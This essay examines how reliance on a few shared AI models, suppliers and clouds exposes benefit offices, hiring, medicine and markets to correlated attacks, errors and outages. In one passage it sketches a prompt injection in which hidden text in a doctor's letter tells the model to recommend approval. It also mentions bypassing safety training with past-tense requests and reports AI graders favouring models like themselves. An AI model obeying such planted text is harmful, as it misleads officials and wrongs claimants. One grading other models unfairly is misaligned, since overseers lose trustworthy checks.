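# How society's reliance on shared AI systems exposes it to attacks, errors and outages, and what policy can do

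## How many sectors came to depend on the same AI systems

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people or equipment. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, banks to assess loans, hospitals to decide which patients to see first, and public agencies to work out who should receive a benefit. Many of these organisations now buy from the same few suppliers and run their software on the same few clouds, which are remote data centres where companies rent out computing power. One attack, error or outage at a supplier can therefore affect organisations as different as a bank and a benefit office at the same time.

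Canada's federal rules on automated decisions apply to anything from simple rule-based programs to advanced AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that only shows an officer a score or a summary. That breadth is sensible, since a recommendation that staff nearly always accept works much like a decision.

### Rules, trained models and foundation models

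In a fixed-rule system, programmers write down every step. For example, Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. A programmer can write that rule as a line of code that halves a disabled applicant's earnings and compares the result with the income limit.

A model trained for one task gets its behaviour from examples. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) handles about a million calls a month with a speech system from the company Omilia that asks callers why they are ringing. According to DWP's *Conversational Platform*, an official record from December 2025, the department collected 80,000 callers' replies over one week and grouped them by reason. The system assigns each new caller to a group and routes the call, but it does not decide claims.

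A product built on a foundation model starts from a large general-purpose model that someone else has already trained. Nevada's employment agency chose this approach for unemployment benefit appeals. Gizmodo reported that rather than training a new model, the state is using Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, to build a tool that finds relevant passages in Nevada law and past appeals and supplies them to the general model along with the case. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials estimate that the tool drafts a ruling in about five minutes, and a human referee must sign it.

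Much of the shared dependence comes from general-purpose AI models, known as foundation models. Companies had outsourced pieces of AI work, such as labelling data, for decades, but *AI Supply Chains* (2025) says that foundation models made AI cheap and accessible enough for its use to grow rapidly. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, while renting one costs little. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that if this trend continues, a small number of similar models will power a great many AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

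### One benefit claim and the layers beneath it

In a hypothetical county benefit office, software reads a woman's application for disability benefit and her doctor's letter, and an officer receives a draft recommendation to approve or refuse her claim. That draft depends on six underlying layers.

The first is the input data. The office produced almost none of it. The letter came from a clinic, the wage record from an employer, and the proof of identity from a central service that other agencies also use. The Independent reported, for example, that DWP uses an AI tool for one health-related benefit that compares the condition a claimant enters with a centrally maintained list and picks the closest match. The tool is correct 87 per cent of the time, by the department's figures. A gap in such a list affects every claim checked against it. The officer handling one claim is unlikely to notice,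 because a wrong entry looks like any other entry.

Many American states also rely on the same firm for the application, the program on the officer's screen. At least 25 have given the consulting firm Deloitte contracts to build or run the systems that control access to Medicaid and similar benefits, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*. The reporters found that Michigan's system had wrongly refused disabled people or steered them into more limited coverage, and that similar problems had come up in Tennessee and Texas. It is unclear whether the states share any faulty code, and officials in one state cannot easily find out because they can't see what Deloitte wrote for the others. Deloitte replied that it had found no anomalies causing routine denials, and that each state owns its system and sets its own specifications. But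 in its bid for Michigan's business, the firm presented its work on similar systems in 31 other states as an advantage.

DWP also runs a scanner that reads about 25,000 letters a day and flags people who may need urgent help, though it plays no part in deciding entitlement. The scanner relies on a model called BART, from Facebook AI, according to another official record, DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The scanner turns each label into a statement, for instance that a letter concerns financial hardship, and the model estimates how well the letter supports it. Any other organisation can use the same model, which would have the same weaknesses. DWP knows which model it has because its own project team, staffed mainly by developers from the consulting firm Accenture, chose it. A buyer of a finished product may not know which model it uses, and may know even less about the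 standing instructions that other companies have attached to the model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in the supply chain can add such instructions and that those further down are often unaware of them.

The company that supplies an AI model may not be the one named on the customer's contract. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for news and company announcements about 36 large model providers, then used a language model to extract who supplies what to whom. The resulting network includes 4,520 organisations. It shows, for example, that IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and that ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. Even rival models can have a supplier in common, as the data-labelling company Scale AI has supplied Microsoft, OpenAI, Google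 and Meta. When the researchers checked 50 extracted links by hand, 45 were correct in every detail and one had the wrong status. They could not fully check the other four, for instance because a web page was no longer available. A bigger limitation is that the network leaves out private deals and is less complete further from the large providers, so a county benefit office, for example, would probably not appear at all.

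The model runs in a cloud that many sectors share. DWP's letter scanner runs on Amazon Web Services and Nevada's appeals tool runs on Google's cloud, alongside systems for hospitals, shops and banks. An office that buys from two software companies for safety may discover only when both fail that they rent from the same cloud provider. Some models run on several clouds, but this helps only if the office's own product can switch between them.

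The last layer is electricity. A data centre draws on a regional grid that also serves homes and hospitals, and has batteries and generators to cover interruptions. Cloud customers typically pick a region from a menu and never learn which buildings or substations serve them. Governments have long treated electricity as critical, but Aybars Tuncdogan argues in *Mass Criticality*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the UK's idea of critical infrastructure still centres on utilities and physical assets and takes too little account of the digital suppliers that hospitals, banks and government now rely on.

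The county office can sometimes just ask, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains that grow with little documentation of who depends on whom. A small customer has few means of demanding more. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), on hiring software, notes that customers depend heavily on infrastructure providers, who depend very little on any one customer. Even full disclosure would leave some risks hidden. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that a risk can arise from the way several companies' components interact and appear only once the system is in use.

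### Attack, mistake and loss of service

Trouble in these layers comes in three kinds, and the imaginary office can suffer each of them.

In a deliberate attack, someone tries to change what the system does or take something from it. For example, an applicant could add a line of white text on a white background to a doctor's letter, telling the model to recommend approval. The officer wouldn't see the line, but the model would process it and follow the instruction. Security researchers call this type of attack prompt injection. If the line works in one county, it may well work in every county with the same product.

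Errors can also occur without an attack. For example, the supplier could install a new version of the model overnight that misreads monthly pay as weekly pay. Part-time workers would then appear to earn four times their actual pay, and the drafts would recommend refusing their applications, though nothing on the screen would look wrong.

When service is lost, the system produces no drafts. If the cloud region fails, claims pile up, and the two officers who remember how to assess them by hand have retired.

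Attacks, errors and outages need different defences. An attacker adapts to the defences. An error can go unnoticed for months, whereas everyone notices an outage within minutes and the difficulty is to keep working. A single incident can fit more than one of these categories. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, which was an error at the supplier and an outage for the people who relied on those computers. It therefore helps to consider the cause of an incident separately from its effect on the people relying on the system.

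### Terms for shared weakness

NIST, the American standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The county office's attack surface includes its upload page. It also includes the supplier's update process and the data behind the model, neither of which the office can guard.

A *failure mode* is a particular way a system can go wrong. When Nevada's agency tried its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and sometimes missed some of the appeal documents. The agency's director says staff have fixed both failure modes.

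A *single point of failure* is one component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several systems from one shared cause, and it is more dangerous because the systems may look separate. The idea comes from safety engineering. Nuclear plants duplicate their safety equipment so that a spare can take over. *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, explains how a shared cause such as bad maintenance can disable the original and the spare together. Computers made the problem harder because every copy of a program contains the same fault. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, took up the subject after its technical advisers raised it in 2003 and 2005, and found that experts still disagreed about how to show that digital safety controls were free of such failures.

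Both ideas carry over to AI. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the risk posed by one very widely used model from the risk that several models fail together because their makers used similar data or designs. An office that bought a second model to check the first would have addressed only the risk posed by a single model.

*Algorithmic monoculture* is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) compares it to farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines the term more strictly, as a single algorithm making all the decisions in a domain, and warns against condemning monoculture based on the farming analogy alone.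 Few real markets meet the strict definition, so the looser one is more useful for describing real organisations.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reports that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, and affect billions of users (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A fault in one model can spread to every application that relies on it, and so into several sectors at once. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, because separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways. No one can easily see everything that a given model supports, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult.

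This is a synthesis of other people's research. It says that faults can spread but doesn't estimate how often they do or how much harm they cause. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explained this gap by noting that little research existed on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI. The statement is still a good reason to investigate the danger.

### Why a trained model is hard to repair

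Programmers can trace a fault in ordinary code to a specific rule. Finding it can take years, but they can then rewrite the rule and test the result. In 2024, mental health advocates complained that Michigan was enrolling disabled people in a plan that covered little beyond family planning. The state sent Deloitte a change request, and since January 2025 the system has had to check every other kind of coverage before it approves that plan. The state maintains that it was not correcting an error.

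A trained model contains no such line, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights that training adjusts. DWP's rather small model has about 406 million weights, and large models have billions or trillions. Each behaviour is spread across many weights, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that researchers often could not trace how a given input led to a given output. If the county's model misreads pay slips, nobody can fix the error by editing a line about pay slips.

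Engineers can change the model's instructions, filter its output, adjust the thresholds at which it flags something, or train it further. Each of these fixes may miss cases or cause problems elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. Fixes can also cover less than they appear to. People have bypassed safety training just by putting a forbidden request in the past tense.

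Buyers have begun to write this uncertainty into contracts. Nevada's agreement with Google requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. That target would be odd for conventional code that performs a fixed calculation, such as halving someone's earnings. When a supplier changes a shared model, the change affects every customer using it, including those for whom the old version worked.

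### Kinds of evidence

How serious these risks are depends on several kinds of facts, and no single method can establish them all. Mathematical theory can identify when sharing a system makes failures worse and when it does no harm. Experiments can test whether different models get the same cases wrong, and whether an attack designed for one model works on others. Researchers need records of decisions made by systems in use to learn what happens to actual applicants and patients. Outage records show how often services stop, for how long, and which other services fail with them. Investigations by courts, auditors and journalists can reconstruct how a particular mistake happened and why nobody caught it sooner. Incident reports show which attacks have happened outside the laboratory, but only those that someone noticed and disclosed. Surveys can show how far organisations say they depend on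 their AI suppliers, and whether they think they could manage without them.

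## Theory: when sharing a system makes failure worse, and when it does not

A second check on a decision helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose a county benefit office runs two programs to catch forged documents, and each misses 1 per cent of forgeries. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one program does not change the chance of a miss by the other, both programs will miss 1 per cent of 1 per cent of forgeries, or 100 in a million.

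Now suppose a tenth of each program's misses come from a shared cause, such as a type of forgery absent from the data that both suppliers used for training. Both programs then miss 0.1 per cent of forgeries because of that cause. Each also misses a further 0.9 per cent for unrelated reasons, and those misses coincide in 0.0081 per cent of cases. Together, the programs let through about 0.108 per cent of forgeries, or 1,081 in a million, roughly eleven times as many as if all their misses were independent.

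Improvements that leave the shared blind spot in place barely help. If both suppliers halved their separate misses, the number of forgeries that get past both programs would fall only from 1,081 to about 1,020 in a million. If they instead added a third program with the same blind spot, about 1,001 would still get past all three.

The calculation is different for organisations that don't check one another's work. If 100 such organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year, the expected number of failures is one a year, whether or not they share a system. With separate systems that fail independently, there is at least one failure in about 63 per cent of years, but more than five in a year only about once in 1,900 years. With a single shared system, all 100 organisations fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99.

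Whether it is worse for organisations to fail together depends on whether they can stand in for one another. If one hospital's system fails, ambulances can go to the next hospital, unless that one has failed too, which is more likely if they share a system. But sharing helps where a service needs several organisations to work at once. A claim that must pass through three agencies, each out of action on 1 per cent of days, gets stuck on about 3 per cent of days if the outages are independent and on only 1 per cent if the agencies share a system.

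### Attackers and uniform software

These calculations assume that sharing a system does not change its chance of failing. That is reasonable for random faults, but attackers choose their targets, and a system with more users is a more attractive target.

Seven security specialists made this argument about Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). In 2002, Windows accounted for 94 per cent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. The paper pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The worms spread fast because nearly all machines had the same flaws. Attackers also did not need to buy computing power, because they could take over "other people's investments". A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the paper, but said the specialists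 had reached their conclusions independently.

Suppose an attack on one piece of software costs $50,000 to develop and steals $1,000 from each benefit office that uses it. If 100 offices all use different software, no attack is worth developing. If they all use the same software, one attack brings in $100,000. But offices that share software can also share the cost of securing it. If each pays the supplier $1,000, together they can fund a $100,000 inspection that none could afford alone. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger, because that depends on how much of the money the supplier spends on security and how hard the remaining flaws are to find.

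Geer and colleagues added that a spare computer with the same flaw is no defence against an attack that can reach both machines. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government, so that an attack on one system would spare at least half of them. An attacker could still combine attacks on two systems, and Nimda had already combined five ways of infecting computers, so variety makes a universal attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

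Their estimate that Microsoft's products would contain 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems is much weaker, because they inferred it from the amount of code rather than counting flaws. The argument for variety doesn't depend on this estimate, since even a well-made product is a single target if everyone uses it.

### What sharing improves

A supplier with many customers can learn from more cases and spread the cost of good engineering. If the shared system halves each organisation's yearly chance of failure, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected number of failures among the 100 organisations also halves. But in one year out of 200, on average, all 100 fail together. A society might sensibly accept that trade-off for software that sorts job applications but not for software that dispatches ambulances.

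Sharing also means that one repair can reach everyone. In 2003 this depended on each customer installing it. Microsoft had issued 39 security fixes by mid-September, about one every six days, and some customers delayed installing them for fear of breaking something else. A fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm struck. A cloud supplier can now replace the software for all its customers overnight, which removes the delay but also means that cautious customers can't wait for others to try the new version first.

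Some faults may also be easier to find in a shared system. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when one algorithm's ranking decides who gets hired, an investigator looking for discrimination has only one ranking to examine. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

### Why firms may choose a shared ranking that makes them worse off

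Sharing a system can do harm even if nothing breaks and nobody attacks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed how two firms can each sensibly choose the same, more accurate algorithm and both end up with worse employees.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy a ranking from the only vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms buy its ranking, they get the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

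Any harm from sharing the algorithm falls on the firm that hires second. If both firms use it, the first hires the top-ranked candidate and the second gets the runner-up. If the second firm relies on its own staff instead, it gets their first choice, unless the first firm has just hired that person. The staff's first choice can be a better hire than the algorithm's second, even if the staff's independent judgment is slightly less accurate.

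A small example makes the trap visible. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 2 for staff and about 2.17 for the algorithm, staff put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

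| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would get if both relied on their own staff. Their combined result is highest, about 2.51, when only one firm uses the algorithm, and falls to about 2.47 when the second firm adopts it too.

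Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be worth more, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, since better candidates are then left to choose from.

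The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' staff. If a firm's rival uses that algorithm, the firm prefers its own staff because they provide a separate opinion. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either, given that its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, the firm would do better still if both firms used staff, so both would gain by giving up the algorithm together. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, it becomes each firm's best choice whatever the other does, but both firms are still worse off than if they had both used staff.

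The result applies only within a limited range of accuracy. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the staff, both firms gain by sharing it. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold for three candidates when the errors are Gaussian or Laplacian. With 15 candidates and Laplacian errors, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing makes no difference.

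The losses in the worked cases are also modest. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the loss is about 4 per cent, and in another each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A loss that small would be very hard to notice, since no single event would draw attention to it.

A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), proves a limit on the damage. With any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, the best possible total value of hires is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself. The proof compares the best set of hires with the actual one. If rivals have already hired people worth at least half the best total, the firms together already have that value. Otherwise, people worth more than half were still available, and firms could have gained that value by changing their source of advice.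 Since no firm wants to change, they must already be doing at least that well.

This guarantee holds only if no candidate has negative value and every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can be so biased that they systematically reverse the order, the loss is no longer capped. Kleinberg and colleagues prove weaker limits for milder bias. Even the basic guarantee allows half the possible value to be lost, so it rules out a catastrophe in hiring quality but doesn't show that the usual loss is small.

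### Who goes without when the number of jobs is fixed

An average can hide what happens to one applicant. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask when a flawed algorithm wrongs the people it rejects. If the few graduates of one college in a lender's training data all happened to default on their loans, a model could learn to refuse every graduate of that college. If only one lender uses the model, a graduate who would repay can borrow elsewhere, and Creel and Hellman see no moral wrong in such an isolated mistake. If most lenders use it, that graduate loses access to loans altogether. They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and that serving the lenders' own interests may not be enough.

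Hedden and Raghavan reply that this picture leaves out the other applicants. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job however many algorithms the employers use, though sharing an algorithm changes who those ten are. Even when firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one may be hired by the next, because the first firm's runner-up moves to the top of the list once its first choice has taken the job.

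The paper's example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire in turn for one job each. Nothing is known about the algorithms that rank the candidates, so all six possible rankings are equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job when ranked last, which happens in two of the six rankings. If the firms have separate rankings, there are 36 combinations. C goes without a job when the first firm ranks someone else top, as it does in four of its six rankings, and the second firm prefers the other remaining candidate to C, as it does in three of its six. That makes 12 combinations out of 36, so C's chance of going without a job is one in three either way.

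In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues warned that monoculture could exclude the same groups everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan find that whether 90 firms are more likely to shut out a whole group by sharing one algorithm than by using separate ones depends on the kind of bias. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is bound to shut a group out. If none does, a shared algorithm never shuts out a whole group, but separate ones occasionally could, because people can miss out without coming last on any firm's list. Somebody whom all 90 firms rank second, for example, gets nothing if each firm hires a different favourite.

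Variety doesn't guarantee that rejections rotate among people, either. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs and B doesn't. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms again hire A and C, and B is still out of work.

The reply is convincing about the number of jobs, but less so about the earlier stage, when software decides which applications a human recruiter will read. Creel focuses on this stage in an unpublished manuscript, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it. The number of people who have at least one application read by a recruiter isn't fixed. If ten employers each read 100 applications, these could come from the same 100 people or from 1,000 different people. Creel argues that applicants whom the software shuts out could reasonably reject the whole arrangement if a cheap alternative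 would get more people's applications read, and she favours having each firm introduce some randomness.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that having an application read is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. A sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They accept that an interview can bring practice and confidence, and that being considered by a person might matter in itself. Creel's side can also argue that it matters how long people stay out of work. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) find more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They note that repeated rejection can discourage people from applying and that long unemployment lowers their later chances. The unluckiest applicants may therefore fare very differently in two markets with equal unemployment.

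### Pooling what separate algorithms know

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using estimates that contained random errors. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that all relied on one equally accurate estimate. But firms hired slightly better people still when they shared an algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates.

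The same pattern appears when decision-makers learn from experience. If bad luck makes a good candidate perform poorly at first, everyone who sees the same record may stop giving that person a chance. Separate groups are less likely to make the same early mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that people who share one record of a simple choice between two options are more likely, in the long run, to misjudge which is better. In a hiring simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate systems beat an ordinary shared one. A system that pooled everyone's initial information lost the least value.

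This is a good argument for combining algorithms where possible. Combining them may be impractical, though, because someone must still collect the different information and pay for the separate judgements. Separate algorithms also help less when their errors are correlated, as Hedden and Raghavan expect of algorithms with overlapping training data.

These simulations leave out the loss of resilience from combining algorithms. An average of 100 algorithms is more accurate than any one of them, but it is also a single program, which one faulty update can stop. The arrangement that chooses employees best may therefore hold up poorly in an attack or outage.

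### Fraud checks, diagnosis and power grids

The fixed-number argument applies only when every place will be filled and only one person can hold each place. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to university admissions and, roughly, to lending, but leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They admit that it fails for film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. It also doesn't cover outages in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues note that a long outage at the screening company HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers, and a vacancy that stays open doesn't give anyone else a job.

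Most benefits are not limited to a fixed number of people. When a fraud check wrongly blocks an honest person's claim, no other claimant receives the money. Suppose three agencies each wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest people. If their checks are independent, about 3 per cent of people are flagged by at least one agency, and one in a million are flagged by all three. If they share a check, all three agencies flag the same 1 per cent and no one else. The total number of wrongful flags is the same, but people who lose every source of income at once can lose their homes. A fraudster who finds a gap in the shared check can also use it at all three agencies. Investigations, however, can be limited in number. If an agency can investigate only 500 claims a month, sharing a check affects which claims it investigates, though the number of honest people among them can still vary.

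In diagnosis, whether sharing a model makes failure worse depends mainly on whether patients get a second opinion. If each patient gets only one reading, a shared model that misses 0.5 per cent of tumours is better than separate models that miss 1 per cent. If two hospitals read every scan and either can raise the alarm, two independent models that each miss 1 per cent together miss only 0.01 per cent. Reading the scan twice with the shared model would still miss 0.5 per cent, fifty times as many. However, using two different models also produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly raises the alarm for 5 per cent of healthy patients, two independent models together do so for nearly 10 per cent.

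In a power grid, the harm also depends on whether losses exceed a threshold. A grid might have ten power plants of equal size and enough reserve to replace three. Each plant's control software has a 1 per cent chance of disconnecting it during a storm. If the errors are independent, four or more plants disconnect in about one storm in 500,000. If all ten plants run the same software and it makes the same error at each, they all disconnect in one storm in 100. The expected number of lost plants is the same in both cases, but the reserve is too small whenever the shared software fails. Hedden and Raghavan's reply offers no reassurance here, because one plant's failure doesn't prevent another's.

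### A model of AI trading

In financial markets, one failure can also make the next one larger. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market in which some investors trade on AI predictions and others on human judgement. Each AI prediction combines the asset's true value, an error shared by all the AI systems and an error of its own. With many traders, the individual errors largely cancel out but the shared error remains, so the AI traders all buy or sell too much together.

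The model then adds feedback from prices to the values they measure. If a company's share price falls too far, for example, it may have to pay more to borrow, which makes the company worth less. AI systems that learn from the new prices then predict lower values and sell again. If each round produces a fraction *r* of the previous round's damage, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) times the first round's damage. In the model, *r* is the share of investors using AI, times the similarity of their predictions, times the strength of the feedback, divided by a measure of how far trades move prices.

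Meng and Chen put the AI share at about 0.70, the similarity at 0.60 and the feedback at 0.28. They calculate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so extreme losses would be 18 to 54 per cent larger than in a market without AI traders. Without the feedback, common errors make prices more volatile but the multiplier stays at one. They also assume that people lose skill as they rely on AI, which makes it harder to return to human judgement after a crisis than it was to give it up.

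Meng and Chen used 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. Large managers' portfolios became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.089 to 0.100 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The change is small, and the growth of index investing could produce a similar one. The reports are quarterly, so they can't show a crash that unfolds in minutes, and the paper's minute-by-minute figures come from the model. Meng and Chen acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on the parameters they chose and that they have not established the feedback as a cause.

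Their claim that the danger accelerates because AI trading makes markets thinner has a further problem. They define one quantity as the price movement that a trade causes, then treat a fall in it as a loss of market depth. In the standard theory they build on, a smaller price movement means a deeper market. The basic mechanism of common errors and feedback doesn't depend on this step, but the range of 18 to 54 per cent depends on that quantity and is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

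## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes

If the county benefit office pays a second company for a model that checks the first model's drafts, how much the check helps depends on how often both models get the same claims wrong. Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors.

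### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. A better measure is how often they choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, two wrong models will agree a third of the time by chance.

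In practice, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Australia are more likely to guess Sydney than Darwin, even if they have never met. Agreement above a third therefore doesn't prove that two models share a defect peculiar to AI. Shared mistakes are a problem for a buyer whatever their cause, because a second model that also picks Sydney can't correct the first.

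When answers are either right or wrong, researchers instead count the cases that both models get wrong. If one model fails 100 of 1,000 tests and another fails 50, they would fail about five of the same tests by chance. Many studies express any excess over chance as a correlation, which is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when two models fail on exactly the same cases.

### Benchmark answers from more than 350 models

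In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public collections of test results. Stanford's Helm holds the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options, and the rate there was 60 per cent on average. The collection from the AI company Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. The rate there was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

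Shared origins explain some of this agreement. In the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. In the Helm data, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, a small difference given that the average pair agreed 27 points more often than chance. Accuracy mattered more. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models on errors about 5.5 points more often, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate.

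Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed. They know of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who bought both as a safeguard against errors would in effect be relying on a single model.

Multiple-choice questions are very different from benefit claims, which have no list of options and often no agreed answer. Kim and colleagues tested something closer to real decisions. They had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms had used one model, 75 per cent would have got none, and if the firms' rankings had been unrelated, almost everyone would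 have got at least one. Using a variety of models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected everywhere, but the firms' rankings were still far from independent. Some of the 20 per cent were probably unsuitable, and the choices were simulated rather than made by real employers.

### Why better models agree more

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. It subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance, and it accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

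Neither paper establishes why better models share more mistakes. One possible reason is that they already get the easy questions right, so only misleading ones remain. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake.

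Models can still make the same errors without any copying, because some documents are harder to read than others. Suppose one document in ten is hard, and two models each miss 10 per cent of the hard ones and none of the others. Each model misses 1 per cent of all documents. Even if each misses hard documents at random, independently of the other, both will miss the same 0.1 per cent of all documents, ten times the 0.01 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expects the overlap in AI suppliers' training data to add to this problem.

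### Models that check other models

Goel and colleagues tested AI models as graders of other models' work. Nine models graded the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. One grader, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen series, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, though that model had scored only 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test. The same grader marked 67 per cent of the answers from a model in Meta's Llama series correct, compared with that model's multiple-choice score of 51 per cent. All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. This is a correlation. A proper test of cause would require making a model less similar without also making it worse, and the researchers point out that nobody yet knows how to do that.

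Adding models to a panel helps less than their number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven suppliers whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent.

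Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models together were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Panels of ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets of sentences that Kohli used, so people also share mistakes, but less than the models do.

Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models on the panel. An office using the Claude and Gemini models would therefore have got less variety than one using the two OpenAI models.

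Changing the type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper decision models at grading work against written criteria. Both kinds made mistakes in the same places, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier models. This may be because the models share training, because they all read the criteria too literally, or because the human graders followed unwritten conventions.

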